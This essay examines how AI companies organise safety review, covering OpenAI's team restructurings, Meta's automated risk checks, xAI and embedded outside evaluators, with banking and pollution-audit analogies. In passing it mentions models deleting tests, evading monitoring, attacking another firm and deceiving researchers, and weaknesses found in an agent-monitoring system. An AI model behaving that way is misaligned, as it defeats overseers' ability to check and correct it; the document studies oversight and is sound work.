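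| October 2024 | AGI Readiness | Advice on preparing for highly capable AI | OpenAI dissolved it |
| Early 2026 | Mission Alignment | Promoting the company's mission | OpenAI moved its seven employees to other teams |
| July 2026 | Safety systems | Safety engineering and evaluations | OpenAI put it under a vice president of research and safety |
| End of July 2026 | Preparedness | Assessing and containing catastrophic risks | OpenAI divided the work by subject but denies disbanding the team |

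OpenAI said it was spreading the Superalignment researchers through its research organisation to help it meet its safety goals. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company, and Leike complained publicly that safety culture had come second to "shiny products". Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli* cited his criticism when it covered the 2026 changes. More safety researchers left over the following months. Fortune (2024) asked whether OpenAI's profit motive was leading it to take dangerous risks, and a spokesperson replied that the company was proud of its safety record and its scientific approach to risk.

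AGI Readiness, which advised on policy, closed when Miles Brundage left in October 2024. (He later co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*.) Neither group's main job was to approve or block models, so their closures provide little evidence about integrated review.

In 2025, OpenAI changed how it organised safety review. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela had stepped down as head of Preparedness and become an intern in a team working on healthcare. A spokesperson told the newsletter Obsolete that OpenAI had restructured its safety organisation and consolidated "all governance" under the Safety Advisory Group. The change more clearly separated the people who produced evidence about a model from those who advised on what to do about it.

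OpenAI's Mission Alignment team had even less to do with review than the groups the company closed in 2024. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, OpenAI created the team in 2024 to promote the company's stated mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became OpenAI's "chief futurist". OpenAI lost some internal advocates when it closed the team, but the closure didn't put a safety reviewer under a launch manager.

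The July 2026 merger comes closer to doing that. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that OpenAI's safety teams would now answer to Mia Glaese, in the new role of vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, whose work as head of safety systems had included evaluations of dangerous capabilities, was leaving, and Saachi Jain took over his role on an interim basis, under Glaese. By Stan's count, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader.

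Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, explained the change in a memo to staff that WIRED obtained. He wrote that the demands on safety were growing because the company was training models much faster and releasing them on shorter cycles. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, he said safety work should be "integrated with frontier-model development, with an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

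This is a serious argument, because a review of fixed length takes up more of a shorter schedule. OpenAI had six months between training GPT-4 and releasing it, so a four-week review would have taken up about 15% of that time. If a company allowed only six weeks, the same review would take up two thirds. Reviewers who have followed the model from the start could finish sooner. But a shorter schedule also makes each day of delay more noticeable, so the change Chen describes would put more pressure on reviewers while making their knowledge of the project more valuable.

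In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness. OpenAI denied this and told Constantin that it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) includes the same statement. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

Both sides agree that senior people in existing teams are now responsible for particular risks, but they disagree about whether those people still make up a Preparedness team. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led Preparedness since February, stayed at OpenAI to focus on AI systems that improve themselves, according to Adnkronos.

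A safety review team's access to information and reporting line matter more than its name. Constantin objects that no single team now reviews all of a model's risks together. For example, a model might score just under the danger thresholds for biology and hacking and also be good at evading monitoring. Three specialists could each judge their own area acceptable, but someone would still have to consider the combination. OpenAI could reply that Jain and the Safety Advisory Group do that.

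If Jain still reports to Glaese, the people who assess catastrophic risks report through her to an executive who is also responsible for research. That is close to integrated review, although the Safety Advisory Group still makes a separate recommendation. Sandhini Agarwal, who chaired the group at the time of the 2025 changes, left in July 2026. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists her among several safety leaders who had left.

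It is too early to know whether the merger made review better or worse. Supporters can point out that OpenAI paused some training and held back Astra within weeks of the merger. But the company had just discovered that its own models had attacked another firm, and almost any management would have slowed down after that.

### Meta's product reviews

In 2025, Meta changed a different kind of review, its risk assessment of new features for Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. For years, risk assessors had to approve these features before product teams could release them. They considered whether a feature could violate privacy, harm children or spread misleading content. In *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks*, Allyn and Bond (2025) reported for NPR on internal documents that set out a plan to automate up to 90% of these assessments.

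Under the new system, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an "instant decision" that lists the risks and the requirements for dealing with them. The team then confirms that it has met the requirements. Manual review is no longer the default, and the product team decides whether to ask for it when a project involves new risks or the team wants more feedback. EMARKETER relayed a report by The Information that privacy teams might also lose their authority over decisions to delay launches.

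Michel Protti, Meta's chief privacy officer for product, described this internally as "empowering product teams". He later argued publicly for early review in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review at Meta* (Protti, 2026). He writes that the company does tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year, and that experts used to spend hours gathering information and filling in forms before a review could start. Automated checks can now find problems while engineers are still writing code, which leaves the experts more time for new and difficult cases. He claims dramatically better outcomes but gives no figures for problems caught or missed.

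Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told Allyn and Bond that most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts and that the company doesn't mainly judge them on privacy. Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch products. Krieger said that some earlier self-assessments had become box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, said that an AI system can't accurately assess risks that depend on how people will use a product.

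Meta answered that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that human experts would still handle new and complex issues, and that it was auditing the automated decisions. Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer, told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that NPR had mischaracterised the plan and that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta". He said that people write the rules in advance, the system applies them, and anything it flags goes to a person. He also confirmed that the process includes a questionnaire and an instant decision, so part of the dispute is over whether applying a rule counts as making a decision.

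Auditing the automated decisions would help Meta measure its mistakes, but it may not catch many of them in time. Suppose Meta does 20,000 reviews a year and automates 90% of them, which makes 18,000. If the system wrongly clears one project in 200, it lets through 90 risky projects. Auditors who checked a random 5% of the automated decisions would look at 900 and expect to find four or five of those 90. They could estimate the error rate and improve the rules, but most of the 90 would already have launched. (These numbers are invented, and Meta may choose its audits more cleverly than that.)

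*More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (The Week, 2025) reports that Meta cut more than 100 jobs from its risk organisation in October 2025. Protti told employees that replacing bespoke manual reviews with a more consistent, automated process had produced more accurate and reliable results. That may be true of routine privacy questions, whose right answers can be written down in advance. But NPR's documents show that Meta was also considering automating reviews of AI safety and risks to young people, where the important problem is often one that nobody thought to include in the questionnaire.

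Meta moved risk checks earlier in development, as advocates of integration want, but it did so partly by removing reviewers, and it did not move Ana's counterparts into the product teams. An engineer who fills in a form about her own feature may know the project very well, but nobody has the job of disagreeing with her.

### Musk's objection to safety departments

Elon Musk has defended a more extreme version of this view. In February 2026, several people who had worked on safety at his AI company xAI left, and former employees complained that little remained of its safety organisation. Musk replied publicly that safety was everyone's job. He called safety departments fake, powerless units that exist to reassure outsiders, and said Tesla and SpaceX had no safety teams either.

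Musk has a point about powerless departments, which can give a board the same false reassurance as captured auditors. But his examples leave out the outsiders who check his companies' work. American regulators can order Tesla to recall its cars, SpaceX needs a licence from the Federal Aviation Administration to launch a rocket, and NASA had to certify SpaceX's capsule before it carried crews on regular missions. xAI needed no comparable licence to release its chatbot, Grok.

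Former employees also disputed that everyone at xAI treated safety as their job. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* relays The Verge's interviews with two of them. One said that many people had become disillusioned with the lack of safety standards. The other said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company" and that Musk regarded safety measures as censorship. Musk attributed some of the departures to a restructuring meant to "improve speed of execution".

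Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports on a lawsuit by the engineer Devin Kim. He alleges that he repeatedly told his supervisors that xAI was failing to prioritise safety, and that the company fired him in September 2025 before he could present his concerns to its leaders. If his claims are true, they show a weakness in Musk's policy, because an engineer who takes it seriously has no protected role from which to object.

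### Integrating safety engineering or integrating review

Most of these arguments are about safety engineering, the work of making a model safer while building it. They are good reasons for developers to think about dangerous data, cheating and misuse from the start, and for safety engineers to sit beside the developers. A company could do all of that and still give the final judgement to someone who doesn't report to the head of development.

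The argument from timing depends on when reviewers get access. Suppose the company gives Ben a seat at the planning meetings, and he too reports two thirds of his problems early. He still sees fewer problems than Ana, so he reports 45% of the total. His reports now lead the company to fix 30% × 0.9 + 15% × 0.3 = 31.5% of all serious problems, compared with 33.6% for Ana's. Giving Ben earlier access removes nearly all of Ana's twenty-point lead without changing his manager.

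The three lines model already makes developers responsible for safety. If they start to rely on reviewers to catch problems, managers can count every serious problem a reviewer finds against the team that missed it. That might tempt developers to hide problems, so the company would also have to reward them for reporting problems themselves.

Chen's argument about influence is harder to answer, because it covers launch decisions as well as engineering. A safety leader who helps plan a launch may be able to change it more easily than one who sends a critical memo at the end. An executive responsible for both research and safety can give engineers time to fix a problem without first persuading another department.

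But if Glaese is in charge of both safety and research, she can also settle a dispute between them in favour of the launch without anyone else hearing it. Suppose Jain wanted four more weeks of testing and the research managers wanted to go ahead. If safety and research had different heads, the two might disagree and take the matter to the chief executive, who would hear both sides. Glaese could decide it herself, and the chief executive might hear only that the model is ready. Whether that happens depends on her judgement and on what the Safety Advisory Group gets to see.

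The remaining question is whether engineers would talk to Ben as they did to Ana when they told her about the deleted tests over lunch. The company could move him to the next desk but keep his separate manager, an arrangement close to what IEEE calls integrated. If the engineers spoke to him as freely as they do to Ana, he would see 80% of the serious problems and report 90% of those, or 72% of the total, compared with her 48%. If they stopped talking when he was around, he might learn nothing extra. But he needs to see only slightly more problems than before to report more of them than she does, so a few lunchtime conversations might be enough, as long as making friends with the people who caused the problems didn't make him less willing to report them.

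## The case for combining the two

Ana, who works among the developers, and Ben, who works apart from them, both leave problems unreported, Ana because she keeps some of what she sees to herself and Ben because he sees less. People who favour a combination want a company to keep reviewers like Ana close to the work and add others whose pay and careers depend on someone outside the development team. These reviewers could be employees in a separate unit, like Ben, or people from another organisation who work inside the company.

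### What a second reviewer adds

In the earlier example, Ana reported 48% of all serious problems and Ben reported 45%. If both review the same model, the company misses only the problems that neither of them reports. If their failures are independent, meaning Ben is no more likely to miss a problem when Ana has missed it, then they both miss 28.6% of the problems (52% × 55%) and together report the other 71.4%.

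Independence is a generous assumption, because a problem that is hard for Ana to find is probably hard for Ben too. Suppose instead that Ben sees only problems Ana has also seen. Out of 100 serious problems, both see 50, Ana alone sees 30 and neither sees the other 20. The chance that both keep quiet about a problem they have both seen is 0.4 × 0.1 = 4%, so they report 48 of those 50. Ana also reports 60% of the 30 that only she sees, or 18, which brings the total to 66. Ana would report only 48 on her own, and the other 18 are problems she saw but kept to herself and Ben reported.

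That calculation assumes that Ana and Ben choose independently which problems to keep quiet about. If Ben is silent only about problems that Ana is also silent about, they bring up 45 of the 50 instead of 48, and the total falls to 63. It would be much worse if Ben got all his information from Ana's reports, because he would learn only about the 48 problems she had already reported and add nothing.

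| Assumption about Ben | Ana and Ben together bring up |
|---|---|
| His failures are independent of Ana's | 71% |
| He sees only what Ana has seen | 66% |
| He sees only what Ana has seen, and is silent only where she is | 63% |
| He sees only what Ana reports | 48% |

Ben needs his own access to the model and the raw results. With only summaries, he can't act as the second reviewer the company is paying for.

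It matters who the second reviewer reports to, because combining Ana with Ben helps only if they fail for different reasons, as they should. Two independent Anas would bring up 1 − 0.52² = 73% of problems, slightly more than Ana and Ben. But two Anas in the same team would hardly be independent, since they would hear the same stories and the same manager could discourage both of them from reporting the same problems. In the worst case they would still bring up only 48%. It is plausible that Ana and Ben would respond differently to pressure from the launch manager, who has no power over Ben, but less plausible that they would differ in missing a danger that nobody in the field has thought to test for.

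Reviewers might also relax when they know that someone else is checking, as builders might. If their failures are independent, Ana and Ben would each have to become 40% less effective before the pair did no better than Ana alone. That seems unlikely, but with two reviewers, developers also have to explain their work twice, and there will be more false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly objects to 10% of harmless models, again independently, 19% of those models will get at least one objection.

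### Internal audit with mixed staffing

Schuett argued that AI companies need internal auditors who report to the board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) explains how a company might set this up. A chief audit executive, who is an employee, proposes what to examine over the coming months, and the board approves the plan.

The company then has to decide who does the auditing. An outside firm has to see sensitive material, but an in-house team is less credible because outsiders may doubt its independence. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in a mixture, in which the chief audit executive works for the company and brings in outside specialists for particular jobs.

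Combining the two makes it easier to give different people different amounts of information, which can range from organisation charts and safety policies to code, logs and the results of model tests. For example, the permanent auditors might read all the logs, while a visiting biologist reads only Ana's questions about pathogens and the model's answers. The company could also let specialists study material only in a secure room, or only for a limited time.

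The auditors can examine three things. They can test the model itself. This gives the most direct evidence about dangerous abilities, but it can hold up a release and the results soon go out of date. They can check the systems around the model, such as monitoring and protection against theft, which matters because a model's refusals offer no protection once someone has stolen its weights. Or they can check how the company makes decisions, which is cheaper and stays valid for longer. Gomez and colleagues note that major AI models come out roughly every 110 days, so an audit of one model a year would miss about two releases out of three. An annual audit of the rules for approving releases would be more useful, as long as the company didn't keep changing them.

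Ben's successors could help Ana most by auditing the decisions. Suppose her manager tells her to test the model only with its safety filters on. Another safety test would probably not reveal the instruction, but an auditor who compared her original plan with her final report could ask who had narrowed the testing and why.

An obvious weakness of the proposal is that the chief audit executive still works for the company, and the outside specialists depend on that executive for their next contract. Gomez and colleagues also had no working example to study. They found little evidence that outside checks on AI companies went beyond particular technical claims to cover how the companies govern themselves.

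### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Until 2026, outside evaluators mostly worked from their own offices, often testing models shortly before release. In September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed bringing evaluators into the companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same and spoke of "employee-like access".

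Anthropic announced its programme on 15 October. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* carries a Reuters report on the terms. Six employees of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, have desks and company computers at Anthropic, and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams.

METR is in the top of three tiers of evaluators. Evaluators in the bottom tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. METR has similar publication rights but much more access.

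OpenAI announced its programme, which has four evaluators, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six people will investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will help OpenAI's researchers analyse models during training.

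| Term | Anthropic, with METR | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets in | Six METR employees | Staff from four organisations, including six from Apollo; OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff |
| Tools | Company computers and internal systems, much like the company's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records; no internal Slack |
| Staff contact | Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to METR | Apollo can talk to employees whom OpenAI has approved, and can suggest others |
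| Scope | Models, safety practices and risk management | A particular task for each evaluator |
| Publication | METR needs no approval | Apollo and Transluce reach their own conclusions; Transluce can't publish results on models that only OpenAI uses |
| Redaction | Narrow categories, and METR can object in public | Confidential material; Apollo and Transluce can explain how the cuts affect their conclusions |
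| Payment | No terms reported | Transluce takes none, but OpenAI pays for computing, equipment and workspace |

METR reviews both Anthropic and OpenAI, so the two arrangements can be usefully compared. Inside Anthropic, it can examine the company's practices as well as its models. At OpenAI, it can decide what to look for, but only within one training run. Even if METR found nothing wrong in that run, the next one might still have many problems.

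OpenAI conceded in a footnote that this was narrower than METR's own proposal. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that METR had asked in October for access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee doing similar research would have. OpenAI and METR had agreed in principle on another assessment, of the systems that monitor OpenAI's models, but were still discussing its scope.

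In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the programme but objects that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An internal auditor would check this, and METR can do so at Anthropic. Transluce may come closer to this role in early 2027, when it and OpenAI intend to do a longer assessment that includes information on how test results affect release decisions.

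Narrow tasks are more practical because six people can't examine everything a large AI company does, and a well-defined question is easier to answer. "Did this training run reward the model for hiding its mistakes?" is a better question for a four-month project than "Is OpenAI safe?" But if the company helps choose the question, it can steer evaluators away from the places where they would find the most.

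### Talking to employees

Ana heard about the deleted programming tests at lunch. Suppose Clara, who works for an outside nonprofit, has a desk in the same office. Whether she hears the story depends on the terms of her employer's agreement.

According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

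Informal conversations between employees and reviewers would be harder under Apollo's agreement with OpenAI. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports that if an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's staff, OpenAI has to be involved before they can have a substantive conversation. An engineer with a casual worry might well decide to drop it. Even when an approved employee tells Apollo something, Apollo can't publish it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

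Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots. She also objected that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack. Slack is useful because employees write there before they know an evaluator will be interested. For example, Clara would learn more from a March message that reads "weird, it deleted the tests again" than from a careful interview answer in June.

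Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI fired that autumn, had been its technical contact for the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to abandon quietly. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list and have a way to get official statements about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

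OpenAI has a legitimate reason for some of these controls. An engineer may be wrong about a rumour, and an evaluator who publishes it could mislead the public. A formal statement from OpenAI guards against that, but the company could require one before publication and still let employees speak freely beforehand. The restriction on conversations causes most of the harm, because it may keep Clara from learning that there is anything to check.

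By early December, people were already arguing about whether the restrictions would spoil the results. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported that the limits might leave Apollo unable to determine whether OpenAI's models can act against users, or whether safeguards would catch them if they did. An inconclusive report would still be informative if it explained what Apollo had asked for and hadn't received, though readers would have to avoid treating "we found no evidence" as good news.

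### Publication and money

An earlier pilot at OpenAI shows how much the publication terms matter. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the three-week pilot in July and August 2026, in which METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine how OpenAI monitors its AI agents. OpenAI's staff accompanied the researchers on site, and the devices they used never left the building. The researchers found several new weaknesses. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public received a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. The evaluators couldn't independently disclose anything it removed.

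The autumn agreements improve on this. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI refused, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. OpenAI has agreed not to make Apollo remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. OpenAI can still ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, so the public may read that Apollo has found a problem without being able to judge how serious it is.

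Transluce's agreement partly addresses this. Transluce sends its full report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone above the development leaders gets an uncensored account. It can also take complaints about access or redactions directly to the committee. But Transluce can't publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so it couldn't tell the public if it found that an unreleased model was deceiving OpenAI's researchers.

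Evaluators also need to publish in time. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside evaluators, published in September, include time to fix problems before publication. This delay makes sense for a security hole, since hackers could read the report. It makes less sense for a finding that a safety test is unreliable, if the company relies on that test to launch a model during the delay.

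Anthropic gave METR stronger publication rights only after a dispute. A few days earlier, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared that trade secrets would leak. Anthropic can still remove information from METR's reports, including customer data, legally privileged material and certain details of model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Some disagreements over what to remove will probably be about architecture, because how a model works can affect how risky it is.

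Transluce refuses payment from OpenAI for the pilot, which removes one reason to please the company. METR has also had a policy of not taking payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though they have given it free access to models and computing credits. Goodfire's position is more complicated because, according to a report by The Information that thezvi relays, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned the company down.

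Even an unpaid evaluator of the most advanced models can't do much without access to them, and the company decides whether to grant and renew that access. Some evidence suggests that criticism doesn't lead straight to exclusion. In May, METR (2026) published a review of an Anthropic risk report and concluded that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR the best access of any evaluator. That is encouraging, though nobody knows how a company would react to a finding that forced it to cancel a launch.

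### The lesson from bank examiners

Anthropic likened its arrangement with METR to the supervision of large American banks, where regulators keep examiners on site. The comparison is good but not entirely flattering.

After the 2008 financial crisis, William Dudley, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to investigate why the New York Fed's supervisors hadn't done more to prevent it. The New York Fed had teams of examiners inside the biggest banks. They worked for the Fed rather than the banks, and they had a public mission and far more access than an ordinary outsider.

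Beim's 2009 report found that the examiners had been too deferential. They depended on the banks for information, and some thought they would get more by avoiding confrontation. They didn't look for problems or follow them up as forcefully as they should have. One person told Beim's team that capture had set in within three weeks of starting the job.

Suppose Clara needs a database that only one engineer understands, and he spends an afternoon helping her even though he is busy. The next week she finds that his safeguard fails on 4% of tests. She could truthfully write that it "fails regularly" or that it "works in 96% of cases". Nobody has paid or threatened her, but she may prefer the gentler wording because she'll need his help again in a fortnight.

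Beim also found that people at the New York Fed were reluctant to disagree with their own bosses and worked hard to reach consensus. An evaluator inside an AI company could face similar pressure from both the company and their own organization. Clara may want to fit in with the engineers around her, and she may also hesitate to contradict the director of her nonprofit, who spent months negotiating access.

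The report is limited evidence about access because it relied on interviews after a disaster and didn't compare resident examiners with similar examiners who worked elsewhere. Beim also blamed a widespread belief that markets would correct themselves, which examiners could have held without entering a bank. So the report shows that a separate employer doesn't guarantee independence, but not how much of the deference came from working inside the bank.

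The New York Fed responded by hiring more specialists, including Carmen Segarra, whom it assigned to Goldman Sachs in 2011. It fired her after seven months. She claimed it did so because she refused to change a finding that Goldman had no adequate policy on conflicts of interest, and she later released secret recordings of meetings. The New York Fed denied her account, and a court dismissed her lawsuit without deciding whose version was true. The recordings cast doubt on whether the old deference had disappeared.

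METR's position differs from that of a bank examiner in two important ways. Bank examiners have the law behind them, and a bank can't send them home. METR works at Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to it. On the other hand, bank examiners' findings are normally secret, whereas METR can publish its own. If METR became too gentle, other researchers could compare its reports with later incidents and say so. (Laws and agreements that require outside audits could eventually give evaluators a firmer right to be there.)

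The number of evaluators also matters. Jacob Krell, a director at the security company Suzu Labs, argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that the bank comparison works against Anthropic, because large banks get whole teams of examiners and rotating staff, while METR has six people. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with what the company produces. An overworked evaluator depends more on employees to tell her what is important, which makes Beim's problem worse.

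### Moving evaluators on

A common remedy for capture is to replace people before they become too attached. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant. They work for the commission and can't own shares in the companies they regulate, and the commission has long set a normal limit of seven years at one site. Their supervisors visit them partly to check that they are still objective, and specialist teams come from elsewhere for particular inspections.

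But in 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining in one place to hold in the high-pressure water. The corrosion had gone on for several years while the commission had inspectors at the plant. A commission task force concluded that the regulator, the plant's owner and the industry had all failed to learn from earlier signs of similar problems. Rotation may help inspectors stay independent, but it doesn't help them recognise what a patch of rust means. It might make that harder, because a new inspector doesn't know what the rust looked like the year before.

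The right length of stay depends on how quickly evaluators learn and how quickly they get captured. Suppose Clara starts out like Ben and becomes like Ana after a year and a half.

| Clara's time at the company | Sees | Reports, of those seen | Brings up | Average so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First six months | 50% | 90% | 45% | 45% |
| Second six months | 65% | 90% | 58.5% | 51.8% |
| Third six months | 75% | 75% | 56.3% | 53.3% |
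| Fourth six months | 80% | 60% | 48% | 51.9% |

With these invented numbers, her employer should replace her after eighteen months, when her average is highest. If it sent a new person every six months, it would keep getting 45%. Apollo's four months and Transluce's six weeks would both fall within the first row. In this example, those stays are too short for much capture, but also too short for an evaluator to learn much that isn't written down. If capture sets in within three weeks, as Beim's interviewee believed, no practical rotation is fast enough, and the evaluator's employer has to rely on other protections.

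Seven years would be far too long for AI. At one major release every 110 days, a resident evaluator would see about 23 releases before leaving, and few of the people who built the first model would still be working on the last. A nuclear plant changes slowly enough for a new inspector to learn it from documents and a colleague's advice. In an AI company, much of what Clara learns in her first year might be out of date by her third, so less knowledge would be lost by replacing her than at a power plant. But few people could replace her, and many of them would have worked at the companies they were supposed to examine. OpenAI's programme includes cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest.

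Clara's employer could stagger the changes so that she overlaps with her successor for a few months. She would introduce the successor to the engineers and explain which problems the company had promised to fix. She might also pass on her opinion of what isn't worth worrying about, so the successor could read the raw test results and write down her own concerns before hearing Clara's.

Colleagues who never work at the company could also check Clara's conclusions. They don't depend on the engineer's help, so they may be quicker to ask why a safeguard with a 4% failure rate counts as good. But they need to see the evidence, and they can't if the company keeps every document on its own premises. Her employer could ask the company to let a second person, who isn't based in the office and doesn't depend on its staff, read the same material there for a few days.

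## Does distance make reviewers more candid?

The case for separate review assumes that reviewers speak more freely when they don't depend on the people they review. In the invented example, Ben was 1.5 times as candid as Ana, just short of the 1.6 times he needed to make up for seeing fewer problems. Researchers have studied how independence affects candour among pollution auditors, accountants and students in laboratory games. Their results differ so much that some would put Ben far ahead of Ana and others far behind.

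### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that could pollute heavily have to send the state regulator an audit every year. Each factory normally chooses and pays its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They randomly chose about half of the 473 factories subject to the audit rule in two industrial regions to use the new system for two years.

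The researchers assigned auditors to these factories at random and paid them a flat fee from a central fund. They also sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year they tied pay to accuracy, paying the more accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

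Near the end of the experiment, the engineers also repeated measurements at factories that had kept the old rules. Auditors there had reported that 93% of readings for airborne particles were within the legal limit, but the engineers found that only 41% were. The auditors had put 73% of their readings in a narrow band just below the limit, where the engineers found only 19%.

The new rules made auditors about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Across all pollutants, the engineers found 44.3% of readings over the limit under the old rules and the auditors reported 15.5%, so the auditors reported roughly 35% of the violations. Under the new rules, the figures were 38.5% and 33.1%, so they reported roughly 86%. These estimates assume that auditors rarely reported violations that weren't real. If Ana reported 35% of the problems she saw and Ben reported 86%,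 she would bring up 28% of all serious problems and he would bring up 43%.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the factories under the new rules, so the new system did more than attract more honest auditors. The dirtiest factories also cut their pollution, presumably because they expected the regulator to hear about it.

But we can't attribute all of the improvement to independence, because Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. There was also tentative evidence that auditors at old-rule factories, who still depended on the factories for their fees, became more accurate when the engineers had recently checked one of their clients.

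Some of the improvement from 35% to 86% probably also came from auditors doing more of the required measurements. Factories under the old rules reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile factory cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors had probably skipped measurements and made up the readings. The new flat fee of 45,000 rupees was enough to cover a proper audit.

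Moving Ben to another department would copy little of this reform. The company would still choose him and pay him, and nobody would repeat his tests. A closer copy would be an industry fund that paid outside evaluators and a regulator that assigned them to companies. Random assignment would also have greater drawbacks in AI, because an evaluator may need months to understand a company's systems, whereas the Gujarat auditors spent about three days a year at each factory and measured a standard list of pollutants. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need time to learn about a client.

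An AI company could copy the repeat measurements more easily. Suppose a second reviewer grades a random 40 of the model's 200 answers to Ana's questions without seeing her grades. No instrument can measure whether an answer is dangerous, so a disagreement doesn't prove Ana is wrong. But if they disagree about ten answers and Ana is more lenient on nine, the company should find out why. If each reviewer were equally likely to be the more lenient one, Ana would be more lenient on at least nine of the ten only about 1% of the time.

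Duflo and colleagues also cite Griffin and Tang (2011), which comes closer to comparing Ana with Ben because it studied two teams with the same employer, a credit rating agency. Both teams judged how risky certain bundles of debt were. The internal surveillance team was more accurate than the ratings team, which was closer to the business side, and the size of the gap predicted later downgrades. This is suggestive evidence that separation inside a company can help, though the teams may have differed in skill or information as well as in their incentives.

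### Taking the client's side

The Gujarat auditors had an obvious financial reason to lie. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, asked whether people who have been working for one side can judge impartially when they want to.

In one study, 139 auditors from a large accounting firm reviewed five made-up cases for which the accounting rules had no clear answer. Half imagined that the company in the case had hired them, and half imagined that they worked for an outside investor. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the others.

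The auditors objected 71% of the time when they worked for the company and 79% when they worked for the outsider. With those reporting rates, Ana would report 57% of all serious problems and Ben 40%, because the small gain in candour wouldn't make up for the problems he misses. A shift of eight percentage points across Ana's 40 unclear answers about dangerous pathogens is about three answers, which would change her verdict only if the model was already close to the limit.

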